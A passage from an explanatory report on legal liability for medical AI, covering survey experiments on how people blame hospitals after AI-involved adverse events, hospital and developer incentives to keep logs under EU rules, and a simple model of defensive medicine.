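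In the first experiment of *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 299 people, nearly all in the UK, to consider an adverse event that involved a physician alone, an AI alone, or both together. Participants rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. Average responsibility ratings were 4.67 for the physician alone, 5.10 for the two together and 5.80 for the AI alone. The likelihood of legal action rose in the same order, from 4.23 to 4.82 to 5.46.

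A second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| Both, "autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| Both, "sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Both, "interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

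Participants held the hospital about as responsible after interactive collaboration as after an error by a physician alone. The other two forms of collaboration brought no clear improvement on the AI alone. In the ratings of whether participants would take legal action, even the difference between interactive collaboration and the AI alone could be due to chance. People who say they would sue often do not, so these ratings are better evidence of anger than of future lawsuits.

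The clinician in the clot case barely interacted with the score beyond seeing it and agreeing with it. Letting clinicians question a score and see its inputs might therefore help a hospital avoid complaints.

Neither study shows how people would divide the blame among a doctor, a hospital and a developer. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought this was because people believe the human operator controls the technology.

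### Better records or more defensive medicine

Supporters of easier proof expect it to make hospitals and developers keep better records, but that depends on how strongly courts react to a missing log. Suppose a hospital faces 100 claims of equal size, and complete logs would show that it was at fault in 30. It would pay 30 claims if it kept the logs, but only 10 if it kept none and patients could prove no more than that. If courts drew an inference against the hospital from the missing logs, and patients then won 20 claims, the hospital would still save money by not keeping logs. Keeping them would save it money only if patients would otherwise win more than 30 claims, by enough to cover the cost of storage.

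A mild adverse inference may therefore achieve little, at least with a hospital motivated only by money. The Directive's presumption of a defect is stronger, but a developer might avoid it by recording less, because a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. The Directive partly closes this loophole, since a product that lacks legally required logging functions can also be presumed defective. This rule will matter more once the AI Act's logging requirements apply to medical devices.

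The main objection to easier proof is that it could encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid risky patients to protect themselves from lawsuits. Wei and colleagues use a simple model to argue that unexplained AI would make this worse. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, and *L* the doctor's loss if held solely liable. A doctor who rejects correct advice loses *L*. A doctor who follows wrong advice loses only a share of it, *sL*, because the manufacturer may bear the rest. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *sL* from following the advice and *p* × *L* from rejecting it, so following is safer for the doctor when

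*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

If the doctor bears the whole loss whether they follow or override the AI, *s* is 1, and following it lowers their expected liability only if it is right more than half the time. If the doctor bears a fifth of the loss after following the AI and all of it after overriding, the AI has to be right only 17 per cent of the time, so a doctor who cared only about liability would follow even a very poor tool. Wei and colleagues think explanations would help, because doctors could use their own expertise to judge the advice.

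The model assumes that rejecting correct advice harms the patient, which is not true in the clot case. There, rejecting the advice means ordering an ultrasound. If the patient has no clot, the scan does little harm and nobody sues. The same self-interested doctor would therefore scan everyone, even patients scored 1.2 per cent, whose scans are not worth doing by the hospital's own valuation. Bernstein worries about this kind of overtesting. He and his colleagues also found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but busy doctors may not have time.

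Making it easier to sue developers should not give doctors the same reason to overtest, since it adds nothing to their own liability. But a developer worried about missed clots could defensively recommend an alert threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.02. Patients would still get extra scans, and clinicians would be blamed for more of the missed clots because they had ignored an alert.

Better access to evidence carries less of this risk than a presumption that the doctor was at fault. A log showing "1.2%, low risk" and no warning would help the patient prove the software error and help the clinician show that sending the patient home was reasonable.
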